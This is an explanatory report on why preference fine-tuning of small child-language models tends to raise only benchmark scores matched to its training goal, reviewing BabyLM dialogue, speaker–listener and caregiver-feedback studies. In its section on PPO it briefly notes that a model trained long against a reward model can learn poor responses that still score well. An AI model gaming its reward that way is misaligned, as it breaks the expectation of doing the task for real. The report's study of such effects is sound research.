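# Why preference fine-tuning often improves only the tests that match its training goal

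## What is preference fine-tuning, and which tests are used to judge it?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that uses judgements about which responses are better to make the model favour those responses. Companies use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and some researchers use it to study how far feedback can teach a model to communicate. When the goal is communicative (replying appropriately, making oneself understood, grasping what a speaker implies), scores often rise on tests of that goal while scores on grammar and world knowledge stay flat. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, tuned a small model to prefer fitting replies to a caregiver's remarks. Its score rose from 64.3 to 68.4 per cent on a dialogue test but fell slightly on a grammar test, from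 56.05 to 55.64.

The training signal or the data may have been too narrow to produce broader improvement, or the grammar test may have missed a change that did occur. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what the training adjusts and what counts as a success on each test.

### From predicting text to preferring responses

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. After "The cats", a decent model of English gives "annoy" a higher probability than "annoys", so "The cats annoy Tim" is normally more probable than "The cats annoys Tim". Comparing two nearly identical sentences is much more informative than looking at one sentence's probability, which is tiny and shrinks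 with every extra word, especially a rare one. A program can also generate text from these probabilities by repeatedly picking a likely next token and appending it.

The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining. It predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and a program compares each prediction with the actual token and uses the error to make a small change to the model's parameters. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not much else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties, while Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's dates in office and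 stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the next-token training on those, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning follows. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token towards one specific answer, whereas preference training compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capabilities, but says in the same book that training on human preferences generalises across domains far better than supervised fine-tuning does. These two claims seem to be in slight tension, and much of the evidence on the pattern this report examines concerns how both can be true.

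Large chat models now often go through another training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The scores of a finished chat model therefore reflect the combined effects of several kinds of training. To isolate the effect of one stage, researchers have to compare the model before and after that stage.

### PPO and DPO

Most of the studies use one of two methods. One is PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method, meaning that the model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the standard recipe. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers used people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. The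 language model then wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO changed the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can also come from any other procedure that turns a response into a number, such as counting the words it shares with a reference answer.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained against it for long enough can learn to produce poor responses that still score well. Developers therefore add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty grows as the tuned model's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, so a change helps only if it adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. InstructGPT's developers applied the penalty at every token.

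*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The data consist of prompts, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. In the study by Padovani and colleagues, one prompt is a mother's question, "what are you playing with huh toys?" The chosen reply is "there's a dog", and the rejected reply, drawn at random from elsewhere in the transcripts, is "there's the sports". Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and it measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO implicitly includes the KL constraint through this copy.

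With PPO, the designer chooses a reward, which is applied to responses the model generates during training. With standard DPO, the designer selects pairs of replies before training begins, and the model learns only from the contrast between the chosen and rejected replies.

### Small models and child-caregiver talk

Much of the research on communicative feedback uses very small models, partly because researchers can control everything such a model has read. Its main venue is BabyLM, a yearly research challenge and workshop that aims to find out how a computational system can learn language from limited input, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). BabyLM's two standard tracks limit training data to 10 million and 100 million words. By comparison, a child has heard no more than 10 to 50 million words by about the age of six, according to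 *BabyBERTa* (Huebner, Sulem and colleagues, 2021).

Of the 100 million words in the corpus that the organisers supply, 28.4 million come from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations with young children. Many researchers contributed transcripts, mostly of casual talk at home but also of laboratory sessions such as reading a book together. Child-directed speech, the language that caregivers address to children, is unlike ordinary training text. In the American English portion that Huebner and colleagues used, sentences average 6.4 words and 42 per cent are questions. In their Wikipedia samples, sentences average about 25 words and questions hardly occur.

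*BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced a new interaction track in the 2025 BabyLM challenge for exploring learning from feedback. A larger model could act as a teacher, and one of the organisers' example systems took its reward from a model of how caregivers react to what children say. A year later Gul and colleagues merged the track into the standard ones. There had been too few entries, and none of them outperformed the models in the 100-million-word track. This is discouraging for interactive training, but the entries differed in many ways besides the feedback, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of feedback alone.

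### How the tests score a model

BabyLM evaluates models largely by comparing the probabilities they give to two texts. The sentences about the cats come from the best-known test of this kind, *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It is made of minimal pairs, each with two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers twelve areas of English grammar. These range from simple ones, like agreement between subject and verb, to subtle ones, like the rule that allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" and forbids "Which is John fixing bikes?" The model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, without having to write anything or follow an instruction. Its score is the share of items it passes.

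A program generated the sentences from templates written by linguists. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that the resulting sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability should still reflect the grammar. This answers the criticism about implausible meanings but doesn't address the lack of variety.

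BLiMP has another drawback for models trained on child-directed speech: many of its words never occur in their training data. Huebner and colleagues therefore made Zorro, which works on the same principle but uses vocabulary suited to child-level corpora. One pair contrasts "where does the bird go?" with "where does the birds go?" But Zorro is also easier in other ways. Its sentence templates are simpler, and Huebner and colleagues left out types of pair on which earlier models had done badly. If a model scores higher on Zorro than on BLiMP, vocabulary alone may not explain the difference.

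*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applies minimal pairs to knowledge of the world. Each item pairs two contexts with two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns either left or right. The targets are "The piano is right of Ali", which is correct if Ali turns left, and "The piano is left of Ali", which is correct if Ali turns right. A model earns half a point for each target to which it assigns a higher probability in the correct context than in the wrong one. Because each comparison uses the same target sentence, a general tendency to assign "left" a higher probability than "right" doesn't improve the score. In nearly all cases, models did worse when the researchers put the questions in a prompt than when they measured the probabilities directly, which suggests that a test's format can hide some of a model's knowledge.

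MMLU, the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, resembles a school or professional exam. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it with 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Each question has four options, as in this invented example: "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver, (B) pancreas, (C) kidney, (D) spleen." Evaluators usually put five solved examples from the same subject before the question, as *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) describes, and mark the answer right or wrong.

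| Test | Size | Score from guessing | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 67,000 pairs | 50% | 88.6% (individuals) |
| Zorro | 46,000 pairs | 50% | no figure |
| EWoK | 4,374 items | 50% | 95% |
| MMLU | about 14,000 questions | 25% | 34.5% (non-specialists), about 90% (experts, an estimate) |

The grammar score of 56 per cent in the dialogue study thus lies only a little above guessing, both before and after the tuning.

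Open-ended answers have no such fixed key, so evaluators often have a second language model, the judge, score them. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes a version of the conversation test MT-Bench in which a judge rates each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence, and the average is the score. Padovani and colleagues also used a judge, but its ratings served as a reward during PPO training. It rated from 0 to 5 how fitting and fluent a child's reply was, such as "Mom, please let me choose the food for myself" in response to a mother's remark about shopping at the grocery store. Because a judge can be used for either testing or training, a gain in its scores means less if the model was trained on that same judge's ratings.

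### Formal and functional competence

A distinction used by linguists and cognitive scientists helps to sort these tests. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) separates formal competence, knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. A speaker needs formal competence to say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language, and the paper discusses four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning.

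Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from the human brain. The areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences do not respond when the same people do arithmetic or reason about what someone else is thinking. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and handle complex social situations. This does not prove that a language model separates the two kinds of competence internally. But Mahowald and colleagues also observed that formal competence emerges from next-token prediction alone, while functional skills often improve with additional fine-tuning. They described the functional skills of models from 2023 and early 2024 as patchy. Models have improved a great deal since, but the distinction does not depend on that assessment.

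Communicative goals fall mostly on the functional side. They belong to pragmatics, the study of how context and speakers' intentions shape what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, repeat a classic example in which Ann asks "Do you sell paste?" and Bill answers "I sell rubber cement". Ann can infer that Bill has no paste, although he doesn't say so. Grammar alone doesn't support this inference, which depends on an assumption about why Bill would mention rubber cement. Mahowald and colleagues allow that some pragmatic reasoning may count as formal, so the border is not sharp.

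Preference fine-tuning does not improve scores on every test of functional competence. EWoK and MMLU measure world knowledge, which is functional by this definition, but in the dialogue study EWoK scores stayed as flat as scores on BLiMP, which tests formal competence.

### Matched tests, general tests and transfer

A matched benchmark tests the same property that the fine-tuning rewarded, often with items built the same way as the training data. For their dialogue test, for example, Padovani and colleagues built a single set of caregiver remarks with fitting and random replies, trained on part of it and tested on the rest. A general benchmark tests grammar, knowledge or reasoning, and was not designed around the goal of the fine-tuning. Transfer is a gain on a task or property other than the one trained.

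Whether a test is matched depends on the training as well as the test. BLiMP is a general benchmark for a model tuned to prefer fitting replies, but it would be a matched test for a model tuned on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Tests can also be partly matched. For example, a test of implied meaning written by other researchers in another format is closer to the goal of the dialogue tuning than BLiMP is, but not as close as the held-out replies, so a gain on it would be modest evidence of transfer.

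## What happened when a small dialogue model was tuned to answer more appropriately?

Padovani and colleagues wanted to improve the turns that a simulated child takes in conversation with a caregiver. They also wanted to know whether better turns might improve other abilities, such as semantic relevance, common-sense reasoning and linguistic competence, so their study tests transfer directly. They tuned one small model in six ways and compared each version with the original on fifteen measures.

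### The model before tuning

BabyLM teams commonly cut transcripts of family conversations into isolated sentences before training. Padovani and colleagues objected that this removes context a child would have, so they trained on groups of three consecutive turns from the English part of CHILDES. In one group, a child says "all gone", the mother asks "where's the kitty?" and the child repeats "all gone". Each group had at least two speakers and at least five words, which excluded exchanges that only repeated a single word. The speaker labels stayed in the text, so the model learned to continue either side of a conversation.

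The model, llamalogue, has 135 million parameters and uses the architecture of Meta's Llama models. The team trained it on 10 million words of these exchanges, making ten passes through the data.

The researchers compared the tuned model with a baseline from the challenge organisers, which *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The baseline is a small GPT-2 model that learned from the mixed BabyLM corpus in 20 rounds. In each round it continued some passages, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrote the continuations to make them grammatical, coherent and relevant. The baseline then trained on the rewritten text, first by next-token prediction and then with SimPO, a relative of DPO, which treated the rewrite as the chosen response and the baseline's own attempt as the rejected one. So the baseline had also gone through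 preference fine-tuning, with feedback that covered grammar, and its corpus was ten times as large as llamalogue's and far more varied. Any of these factors could explain a difference between the two models.

Before any tuning, Llamalogue scored 64.3 per cent on the dialogue test, against the baseline's 58.1. It scored lower than the baseline on almost every other test, including BLiMP, where it scored 56.05 against 72.16. Llamalogue was also tested on eight sets of minimal pairs during pretraining, and only its dialogue score rose steadily to the end. Its score on Zorro, the grammar test with child-level vocabulary, peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined. Dialogue and grammar scores had thus begun to diverge during ordinary next-token training, before any preference tuning.

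### Real replies and machine-written ones

For DPO, the team took caregivers' remarks and children's real answers from transcripts that llamalogue had not been trained on, and paired each answer with a random one. They matched the two replies in length because models tend to give shorter text a higher probability regardless of content. They also dropped pairs in which the child repeated the caregiver's words, so that the model could not succeed just by spotting repetition. About 26,000 pairs remained, of which 18,000 were used for training and 8,000 for the dialogue test.

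Some choices are easy. After "what is it?", the reply "I don't know!" is clearly better than "put my dress down". Others would be hard even for a person. When a mother said "I think they just throw it on the side", the real child answered "you know what Mom?", and the random alternative is "I get this hole". Children change the subject, and random utterances sometimes fit by luck, so a perfect score is probably impossible and a score in the high sixties may be better than it looks. But common questions like "what is it?" occur more than once in the data, so some remarks in the test may also have appeared in training with other replies, which would make the test a little easier.

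A second training set kept the same kind of random replies but replaced the real answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The team prompted it to answer as a typical child, briefly and without repeating the mother's words. It did not always do so. For example, it answered "the bottom ones come off" with the same sentence. The team did not match lengths in this set because they could not easily control how much the model wrote. Both sets came to 245,480 tokens, and the team ran DPO once on each, for ten passes.

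### Four rewards for PPO

To design a reward for PPO, the team had to define what makes a child's turn successful, and they tried four definitions. For each one, llamalogue replied to a caregiver's remark and a program scored the reply.

- **Word overlap.** The reward was the share of words in common with a reply that Llama-3.2-3B had written to the same remark (a smoothed version of BLEU, a measure from machine translation).
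- **Semantic similarity.** A separate model turned llamalogue's reply and the Llama reply into vectors, and the reward was the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the meanings are closer.
- **A judge's score.** The reward was a rating from 0 to 5 by OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The team chose this model over two others mainly because it kept to the required output format.
- **Teacher confidence.** Llama-3.2-3B wrote ten replies to each remark, and the program recorded how probable Llama found each of them. It then checked how many of the ten were no more probable than llamalogue's reply. With *rank* as that share, the reward was 2 × *rank* − 1, so a reply that matched or beat eight of the ten earned 0.6.

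Each of these is a rough stand-in for communicating well. A good reply may share no words with the reference. For example, Llama's ten answers to "You're a nice girl" include both "thank you, mom" and "I'm nice too". Three of its ten answers to "I think they're all friends together, aren't they?" just repeat the remark. The confidence reward may favour short and common answers, because its formula implies that it uses the probability of the whole reply.

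PPO training was also unstable. The reward sometimes dropped abruptly, and some runs crashed. The team had planned three passes through the data but evaluated most of the models after one. The judge's ratings rose by about half a point early on, started to fall at around step 3,000 and then dropped sharply before the first pass was over, so for the model trained on those ratings, the team evaluated a copy saved at step 5,000. Among the other rewards, word overlap stayed very low for a long time and then climbed, similarity rose modestly, and confidence rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 before slipping to 0.5.

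### The scores

All figures are percentages. On the first four tests guessing gives 50.

| Model | Dialogue pairs | BLiMP | Zorro | EWoK | (Super)GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llamalogue before tuning | 64.3 | 56.05 | 65.5 | 50.19 | 51.82 |
| DPO, real replies | 68.4 | 55.64 | 64.8 | 50.12 | 51.72 |
| DPO, machine-written replies | 64.9 | 55.51 | 62.7 | 50.82 | 51.77 |
| PPO, word overlap | 62.0 | 55.14 | 62.5 | 49.65 | 51.12 |
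| PPO, semantic similarity | 61.1 | 56.36 | 64.7 | 49.62 | 52.10 |
| PPO, judge's score | 60.6 | 55.31 | 65.2 | 50.12 | 51.69 |
| PPO, teacher confidence | 63.7 | 55.10 | 63.7 | 50.81 | 51.92 |
| Challenge baseline | 58.1 | 72.16 | 77.7 | 51.92 | 67.91 |

DPO on real replies raised the dialogue score by 4.1 points, or about 330 more correct choices out of 8,000 pairs. The gain was 3.8 points in a second version of the test, which matches the two replies by number of tokens instead of words. The paper's discussion reports that the models outperform "the base model" by 10 per cent on this test, but that margin fits only the comparison between the DPO model and the challenge baseline (68.4 against 58.1). Llamalogue was already 6.2 points ahead of the baseline before tuning, so more than half of the margin comes from other differences between the two models, most obviously that llamalogue was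 trained only on dialogue.

With machine-written replies, the gain was only 0.6 points, even though the gap between chosen and rejected replies widened more during that training run than with real replies. Telling Llama's sentences from children's is apparently easy and does not help much in telling one child's answer from another's. Padovani and colleagues concluded that large models can imitate the surface of child-caregiver talk but have trouble producing an authentic exchange. Two of them later found support for this in a different set of machine-written dialogues. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) reports that in most of that set, at most 5 per cent of utterances were fragments, compared with 31 to 46 per cent in real talk.

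All four PPO models scored below the untuned model on the dialogue test, by between 0.6 and 3.7 points. This result is weaker than the report's pattern would predict, since even the test closest to the training goal did not improve. But the dialogue test only partly matches these rewards. It measures whether the model prefers what a real child said, while three of the four rewards measured closeness to Llama's replies or Llama's rating of the reply, and the fourth used another model's score. In the confidence run, the tuned model's replies went from matching or beating about six of the teacher's ten replies to about eight, yet its dialogue score fell slightly.

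The paper presents DPO as more effective than PPO, and DPO did score higher, but the comparison is not quite fair because the best DPO model learned from real children's replies and none of the PPO models did. The DPO model that learned from Llama's replies is a closer match for the PPO models. It leads them by 1.2 to 4.3 points, compared with 4.7 to 7.8 for the model trained on real replies. A lack of data does not explain PPO's lower scores. The team estimates that the first three PPO runs used about 3 million tokens and the confidence run nearly 10 million, many times what DPO used.

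The tuning barely changed scores on the general tests. BLiMP and EWoK scores moved by less than one point in either direction, and EWoK scores were at chance throughout. On Zorro, which tests grammar as BLiMP does, however, all six tuned models scored below the original. The declines ranged from 0.3 to 3 points and were largest for the word-overlap reward and the machine-written DPO set. Scores on two other tests also changed little. COMPS, which tests whether a model knows which properties belong to which concepts, stayed between 50.7 and 51.6 per cent. Scores on a test of telling real words from invented ones ("sending" against "monding") stayed at around 40 per cent, below chance.

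The last column gives the average score on (Super)GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Evaluators train each model further on a task's own examples before testing it, so the score reflects how good a starting point the model is. The average hardly changed, and on three of the seven tasks Llamalogue and its six tuned versions had identical scores (64.04 on BoolQ, 57.55 on MultiRC and 61.54 on WSC). Seven different models would be unlikely to match this closely if their answers depended on the questions, so most likely they all gave the most common answer every time. In that case, these three tasks could not have shown an improvement even if there had been one.

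### Where scores did move

The clearest exception to the flat pattern is entity tracking, which none of the models was tuned for. In this test, a model reads about objects being moved into and out of numbered boxes and must say what a given box contains at the end. Llamalogue scored 30.7 per cent before tuning. Five of the six tuned models did better, with the judge-trained PPO model highest at 36.0, while the word-overlap model dropped to 16.2. The judge-trained model's gain of 5.4 points is larger than DPO's gain on the dialogue test.

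Charpentier and colleagues explain that the challenge version of this test offers five options, so guessing gives 20 per cent. Llamalogue was therefore above chance from the start, and only the word-overlap model fell below it. Padovani and colleagues took scores between 20 and 40 per cent as a sign that the model actively disfavours correct answers, which would be right if there were two options.

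If the gains are real, tuning for conversation may have helped the model keep track of a situation, which is the kind of transfer the team was looking for. But there is good reason to doubt them, because the entity-tracking score swung between 20 and 40 per cent from one saved copy of the model to the next during pretraining and never settled. A change of five points could easily come from where the training happened to stop. Charpentier and colleagues also found that, across the models in the challenge, entity-tracking scores were more erratic during training than BLiMP or EWoK scores. Repeating each kind of tuning several times would show whether the rise is reliable.

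In a smaller exception, scores fell on two tests of how well the probability a model gives each word predicts the time people spend reading it. DPO on replies written by Llama cut the eye-tracking score from 3.88 to 1.16 and the self-paced reading score from 1.43 to 0.44, while DPO on real replies barely changed either. Both runs used the same method and the same amount of text, so the drop probably has to do with how Llama writes. It also shows that a short DPO run can alter this model's word probabilities enough to change its score on a general test, at least for the worse.

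Charpentier and colleagues list the judge-trained PPO model among the best entries in the challenge's interaction track, although it scored lowest of all the llamalogue versions on the main dialogue test. The challenge ranked models on general language tasks and likeness to human behaviour, not on the dialogue test, which was the llamalogue team's own. In their summary of the study, the organisers write that DPO raised accuracy on "communicative benchmarks", but the gain was only on two versions of one matched test.

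### The team's explanations

Padovani and colleagues call their results "slightly underwhelming" and offer several reasons. One is that BLiMP has many words and structures that are rare or absent in the talk with young children on which llamalogue was trained. This helps explain the model's low BLiMP scores and fits its higher score on Zorro, whose vocabulary suits it. It does much less to explain why tuning left the BLiMP scores unchanged, since Zorro scores did not rise either.

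Their other reasons concern PPO. They suspect that the rewards were too abstract, only indirectly tied to what the benchmarks measure, such as correct grammar, world knowledge and human reading behaviour. They also point to the use of a single reference reply. If llamalogue's answer is sensible but far from the one Llama wrote, the reward pushes the model in the wrong direction. The team had tried averaging over ten references and found the result too noisy. Both reasons are plausible, and the uneven reward curves support them, but neither explains the DPO result. DPO on real replies used no reference answer from Llama and no abstract score. It had the intended effect on the dialogue test, but grammar still did not improve. This is probably because the rejected replies were ordinary utterances by children, so the pairs taught the model nothing about grammar.

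The team describes the work as a pilot. They did not search extensively for good training settings, so a reward that failed here might do better with a different learning rate or KL penalty. They report only one DPO run on each dataset, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. They suggest adding conversations between adults to the pretraining data and varying the strength of the reward at different stages, as children seem to alternate between imitating and experimenting. They also looked informally at llamalogue's output and found that it can continue a dialogue plausibly, which the minimal-pair scores do not measure.

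Padovani and colleagues conclude from their own results and earlier studies that fine-tuning with a communicative goal has so far improved performance only on benchmarks that test for that goal. Their experiment provides one clear case, the DPO run on real replies. The four PPO runs did not improve performance even on the matching benchmarks, and the entity-tracking result may be an exception. One clear case in a very small model is weak evidence for a general claim, so the conclusion depends heavily on what other teams found when they gave models similar feedback.

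## Do other studies of communicative feedback find the same split?

Six other studies trained small models on some form of communicative feedback, and communicative rewards did not clearly raise scores on BLiMP or Zorro in any of them, which agrees with what Padovani and colleagues found. But two of the six also checked the grammar of sentences the models generated freely, and some rewards did improve those results. So the split is not simply between communication and grammar.

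### A game for a speaker and a listener

In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) framed communicative success as a game for two models. One model, the speaker, summarizes a passage. The other, the listener, uses the summary to answer a question about the passage, and its parameters stay fixed. The speaker gets more reward the closer the listener's answer is to the correct one. Closeness is measured with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the correct answer is "in the spring of 1912" and the listener answers "spring 1912", the shared series has two words.

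This reward doesn't directly measure grammar, so the team checked whether grammar affects it. They compared the listener's answers when it was given normal text, the same text in scrambled order, and text without stop words, the small common words such as "the", "of" and "is". The listener answered worse with damaged text, so a speaker with better grammar should get a somewhat higher reward. But the signal is indirect, because a listener asked for a year, for example, can often pick it out of a jumble of words.

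The reward rose during training, and the speaker's style changed. It learned to copy from the passage, which is a safe way to include information that a question might require. When the team penalized length, the speaker became telegraphic, leaving out words the listener could do without. Neither habit made it more grammatical. BLiMP scores stayed near chance, and the speaker's own text contained no fewer grammatical errors.

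The length penalty may have worked against the signal that the team had found beforehand. Stop words help the listener a little, but each one adds to the penalty, so a speaker that drops them can earn a higher reward. The model also began near chance, so its flat score is weak evidence about what the same reward would do for a model that already knew some grammar.

### A reward learned from clarification requests

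Parents seldom correct a small child's grammar outright, but they sometimes ask when they don't understand. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". The caregiver has not named the error and may only have misheard. But if such questions follow ungrammatical utterances more often than grammatical ones, a learner could use them as a hint about grammar.

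In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* under a slightly different title, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) tested whether a model can learn from this hint. They trained language models on large amounts of child-directed speech. They also trained a reward model on real conversations to predict whether a caregiver would respond to a child's utterance with a clarification request. Reinforcement learning with this reward made the language models less likely to produce utterances that would prompt such a request. For comparison, the researchers kept copies of the language models that received no feedback.

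The models trained with feedback produced more grammatical utterances than the copies without it, but they did no better on the benchmarks of grammatical knowledge. Nikolaus and Fourtassi add that other types of feedback could in principle raise the benchmark scores.

The difference may arise because the benchmarks test for errors other than the ones children make. According to Fourtassi, at least 40 per cent of the errors in children's ungrammatical utterances involve leaving out something obligatory, like the subject in "Need some milk", and BLiMP and Zorro do not target such errors. A model could stop making many of them without scoring higher on either test. But the 40 per cent figure comes from children, and the models learned from adult speech, so the models may make different mistakes.

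### Four kinds of caregiver response compared

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) extended this design to four kinds of feedback and is the best-controlled of the six studies. Real caregivers give a child all kinds of feedback at once, and nobody could ethically withhold one kind for years. With language models, the researchers could give each learner a single kind and keep everything else the same.

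The learners were very small GPT-2-style models with two layers and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. They learned only from caregivers' utterances, using 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words. The team then trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback on pairs consisting of a child's utterance and the caregiver's next response. Each reward model takes only the child's utterance as input and predicts a property of the caregiver's response.

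- **Communicative feedback.** The caregiver either acknowledges the utterance ("okay", "yeah") or asks for clarification ("huh?", "what?").
- **Structural alignment.** The caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern, perhaps with other words, as when a child says "I eat" and the caregiver answers "Mommy eats too".
- **Semantic contingency.** The caregiver's response stays close to the child's meaning. A program turned both utterances into vectors and measured how similar they were.
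- **Affective feedback.** The caregiver responds warmly, for example with "that's amazing!" A program for classifying emotions estimated how supportive and approving each response was.

To measure structural alignment, a program labelled each word with its part of speech and listed every pair of neighbouring labels, such as pronoun and verb. The score is the number of different pairs the two utterances share, divided by the number in whichever utterance has more. For example, if a child says "he a lion" and the caregiver replies "he is a lion", the child's utterance has two pairs and the caregiver's has three. They share only the determiner and noun pair in "a lion", so the score is one third. If the caregiver had repeated the child's words exactly, the score would have been 1.

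Training used PPO. The learner received the first one or two words of a real caregiver utterance and completed it, and the reward model scored the result. Very short or unfinished utterances scored −1. A KL penalty and two smaller terms in the training objective kept the learner from drifting into odd language.

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in language model training. The team used three seeds for pretraining, three for fine-tuning and three for generating text, in every combination. This gave nine fine-tuned models for each reward at each data scale, and each model produced three sets of up to 10,000 utterances.

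None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. With so many runs, an unlucky random seed can't plausibly explain this.

For free speech, Liu and colleagues relied mainly on a classifier built for child-caregiver conversation. Fourtassi's group made it by fine-tuning a language model on labels from three annotators, who went through 20 transcripts of children aged two to five and marked whether each utterance was grammatical in its context. Liu and colleagues also used a second measure based on a standard grammar-correction program, and the overall trends were largely the same. They used the classifier's results to estimate how much each reward changed the chance that an utterance was grammatical, adjusting for the rate of made-up words and for utterance length, since longer sentences offer more opportunities for error.

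| Reward | Change after 1 million words of pretraining | Change after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgments | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

These estimates exclude models pretrained on only 100,000 words because those models produced too many non-words and varied too much between runs. The results for clarification requests support Nikolaus and Fourtassi's earlier finding. Acknowledgments and clarification requests together raised grammaticality by 3.3 points at 1 million words and by 2.4 points at 10 million, although the second increase was not significant at the usual threshold.

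Structural alignment succeeds because caregivers are competent speakers and are more likely to reuse a child's pattern if it is well formed. Rewarding the patterns they reuse therefore roughly amounts to rewarding good grammar, even if caregivers don't intend to teach it.

The harmful effect of semantic contingency is more surprising, since this reward is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by a relevant response. Liu and colleagues suspect that reformulations cause it. When a caregiver repairs "he a lion" to "he is a lion", the meaning hardly changes, so the faulty utterance earns a high contingency score. The same repair lowers the structural score, as calculated above. The explanation fits both results, but the team has not yet tested it separately. The contingency-trained models did produce "he a lion" among their ungrammatical sentences.

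Rewards that lowered grammaticality also had other effects. Affective feedback led to longer utterances. Semantic contingency led to more content words than in the untuned models and a more varied vocabulary than the other kinds of feedback. These changes are what the rewards encouraged, or close to it, but anyone who looked only at BLiMP would miss them.

The gain from structural alignment is also hard to interpret. The paper's grammatical examples include "he is a turtle", "I am a monkey" and "you are a good boy". A model that keeps to such safe patterns will make fewer mistakes whether or not it has learned a new rule, and Liu and colleagues do not establish whether theirs learned one.

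### The control that did raise benchmark scores

A flat result is hard to interpret unless some reward could have raised the score. Liu and colleagues therefore added a fifth reward, which they call the topline. They trained its reward model on the sentences in BLiMP and Zorro themselves, to tell grammatical from ungrammatical ones. The rest of the procedure was the same. The learner completed short prompts, received one score for each whole utterance, and adjusted through PPO. This time, scores on both benchmarks rose, and the learner's freely produced speech became more grammatical too.

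The control rules out some uninteresting explanations for the flat results. It shows that a two-layer model can improve on these tests after pretraining, and that PPO can produce the improvement even though a single score for an utterance does not show where the error is. The learner was trained only on scores for its own utterances, never directly on the test sentences, so whatever it learned had to carry over to ranking sentences it had not produced.

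But the reward model was trained on the test sentences with their correct labels, so BLiMP and Zorro are extreme cases of matched benchmarks for the topline. Its gain on them is another case of training that improves the test it was built around. The gain doesn't show that feedback available to a child could do the same, or even that a reward for grammar in general would. To show that, the researchers would have to train the reward model on some grammatical rules and test the learner on others. The better free speech is a more interesting sign of transfer, because neither measure of it was used in the reward.

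The topline models also had the least varied vocabulary, yet their minimal-pair scores improved. So the narrowing caused by the other rewards cannot fully explain why scores stayed flat under those rewards.

### Feedback on stories

*BabyStories*, by Zhao and colleagues, from the 2023 BabyLM challenge, is the earliest of the six studies. It tested whether reinforcement learning could teach small models to write better stories. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies in which interactive training did not improve minimal-pair scores.

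Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, took up the idea with a larger model as the teacher. Their student was a GPT-2 model that had gone through 90 million words ten times. It then continued the same fairy-tale opening 331,200 times, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rated each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward for PPO was

(total rating ÷ 9 + 0.4 × length ÷ 100) ÷ 1.4,

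with length in tokens and a KL penalty on top. The best story from this student received ratings of 2, 3 and 3 and was 76 tokens long, which gives a reward of 0.85.

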